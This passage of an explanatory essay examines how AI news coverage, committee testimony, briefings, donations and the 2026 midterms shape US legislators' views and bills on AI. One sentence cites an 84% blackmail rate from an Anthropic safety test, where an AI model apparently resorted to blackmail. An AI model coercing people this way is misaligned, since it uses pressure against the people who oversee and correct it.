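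The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the messages must have caused the extra clicks. But legislators can click on a story without believing it. They might open a story about a wrongful arrest out of alarm, to prepare for a committee meeting, or to find out what critics of the police are arguing. In some offices, a staff member probably clicked instead. The researchers would have had to ask legislators about AI afterwards to measure a change in belief, and follow bills and votes to measure a change in action. The messages also came from a think tank, so the result may apply better to campaigners than to newspapers.

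### What legislators say about AI

Schiff and Schiff separately surveyed state legislators about their views on AI from December 2021 to early 2022, and 129 of 7,355 offices took part (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Of these, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks would be fairly easy to deal with. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) answered similarly. Almost two thirds of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI at once than to wait.

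The survey's response rate was about 2%, and it probably attracted legislators who were already interested in AI. It also ended months before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show the effect of the later boom in coverage, though it does suggest that some legislators were worried before then. When asked whom policymakers should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, so companies' claims may carry more weight with Republicans.

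The parties in Congress have since diverged on AI. A reporter at the political news site NOTUS sorted 256 members by their public statements and the bills they had proposed for *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. At the state level, Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* links the introduction of AI bills to Democratic leadership, younger populations and higher incomes.

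News coverage alone does not easily explain this split. In 2024, twelve House Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Members of both parties then saw the same launches and warnings but drew different conclusions. They may have read different accounts, since left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasise different AI harms. But Seth Magaziner, a Democratic representative, blamed President Trump's hands-off approach, which he told NOTUS had "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner also recalled first realising how important AI was when Nancy Pelosi, then the outgoing Speaker of the House, told him, so colleagues may influence legislators more than news coverage does.

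Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what legislators believe. When the reporter emailed members to check their categories, staff for several Democrats objected to the label "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that group. One of them, Dave Min, had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians didn't deal with AI's challenges. In his written reply to NOTUS, he called AI's innovation "exciting in so many ways". He may believe both, but a researcher who saw only one statement would have misjudged him.

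### Who testifies, and what reaches the law

Legislators can hear from companies and their critics directly at committee hearings, rather than through reporters. Jacobson and colleagues recorded who testified on two Colorado bills. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on insurers' use of AI or asked for major changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from Clearview AI and one from the security industry's trade association.

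Fourteen of the 26 witnesses on the insurance bill (54%) came from businesses that used AI but did not build it, so a count of "industry witnesses" has the same problem as a count of industry sources in the news. Such a count is also a poor guide to who won. Both bills passed, and Democrats passed the insurance bill on a party-line vote despite the business majority among the witnesses. Two bills in one state can't show who dominates hearings in Congress, but they do show that a side can have the most witnesses and still lose.

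A lawsuit seems to have influenced Idaho legislators in 2019, when they were considering a bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which helps decide whether a defendant can go free before trial. Some legislators opposed regulating the software. Then a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit against Idaho over Medicaid decisions based partly on algorithms. According to Jacobson and colleagues, this interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. The bill eventually passed unanimously and opened documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

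A witness told the committee about the lawsuit, and nothing shows that a news story played any part. The lawsuit also didn't produce the bill, which already existed. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting and amending it. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software could encourage. After opponents objected, the bill's sponsor had also dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias. The lawsuit may have won votes for the bill, but an industry threatened by AI had more influence on its text.

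Matching dates can mislead too. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI and then told reporters. But the prime minister criticised OpenAI when the news broke, so someone comparing only the dates could conclude that the press had prompted him.

A researcher could try to trace the influence of AI news on American legislation by searching hearing transcripts for distinctive figures, such as the 84% blackmail rate in Anthropic's test. A match would show that the figure came from Anthropic originally, but not whether a senator who cited it got it from a newspaper, the system card, a campaign group or Anthropic's lobbyists.

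### Briefings and donations

Direct briefings can influence legislators without press coverage. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a southern state legislature. Working for a group of legislators with a shared interest, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each. He could then compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who hadn't. As the interview's title suggests, he thinks information influences legislators. A company lobbyist might have less success, since legislators know who is paying for the briefing.

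The same method could separate the effects of news coverage and lobbying on AI. Researchers could send some legislators' offices a news article about a risk, give others a briefing on it, give a third group both, and give the rest neither. Without a comparison like this, a legislator who repeats a company's claim could have got it from the news or from a lobbyist.

The effect of donations is even harder to isolate, because donors tend to support candidates who already agree with them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". That is plausible, but NOTUS gives no measure of the effect. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that groups focused on AI safety were far behind the industry in fundraising. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November,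 AI-focused super PACs had spent $44.4 million from groups that want tougher rules and $27.9 million from the pro-industry side. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which favors tougher rules.

### The 2026 midterms

News could also influence legislators through voters. King, Schneer and White (2017) showed in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* that exposure to news makes Americans more likely to take public stands on issues. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and to their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. Neither finding is specific to AI, but together they make it plausible that AI news influences legislators through their most vocal constituents.

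Analysts disagree about whether the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, showed that voters care about AI. In Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

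These accounts can all be right, because something can be a major factor in a vote without changing it. If 56 of every 100 voters named AI but 50 of those would have chosen the same candidate anyway, AI changed at most six votes. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so its count included people angry about their electricity bills. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI mattered through its links to issues such as the economy and corruption, which seems the most likely explanation.

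Ballot measures give a clearer picture of opinion on data centres. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local measures went against the industry. But someone can vote against a data centre without having a view on how capable or dangerous AI models are.

The effect of the campaign money is even less clear. Leading the Future, the pro-industry super PAC, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim. All 11 targets of two groups campaigning against the industry lost, but in a landslide a group can get a perfect record by choosing opponents who would have lost anyway. Axios reported that a super PAC tied to Public First Action spent heavily to support Alex Bores, a New York candidate who supported AI safety rules, but he lost to a fellow Democrat.

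Politicians may act on their reading of an election even if that reading is wrong. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, before the election. Afterward, she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters had backed guardrails on AI. The result can't have given her the idea for the bill, but it gave her an argument to use on colleagues. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill in early 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it. That forecast may reflect some wishful thinking, given who funds Transformer.

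In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies and advises them to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. The firm has a financial interest in this advice. It also tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Legislators could therefore ask hostile questions at a hearing about a promise a company made to get good coverage of a launch, even if the coverage didn't change any legislator's mind.
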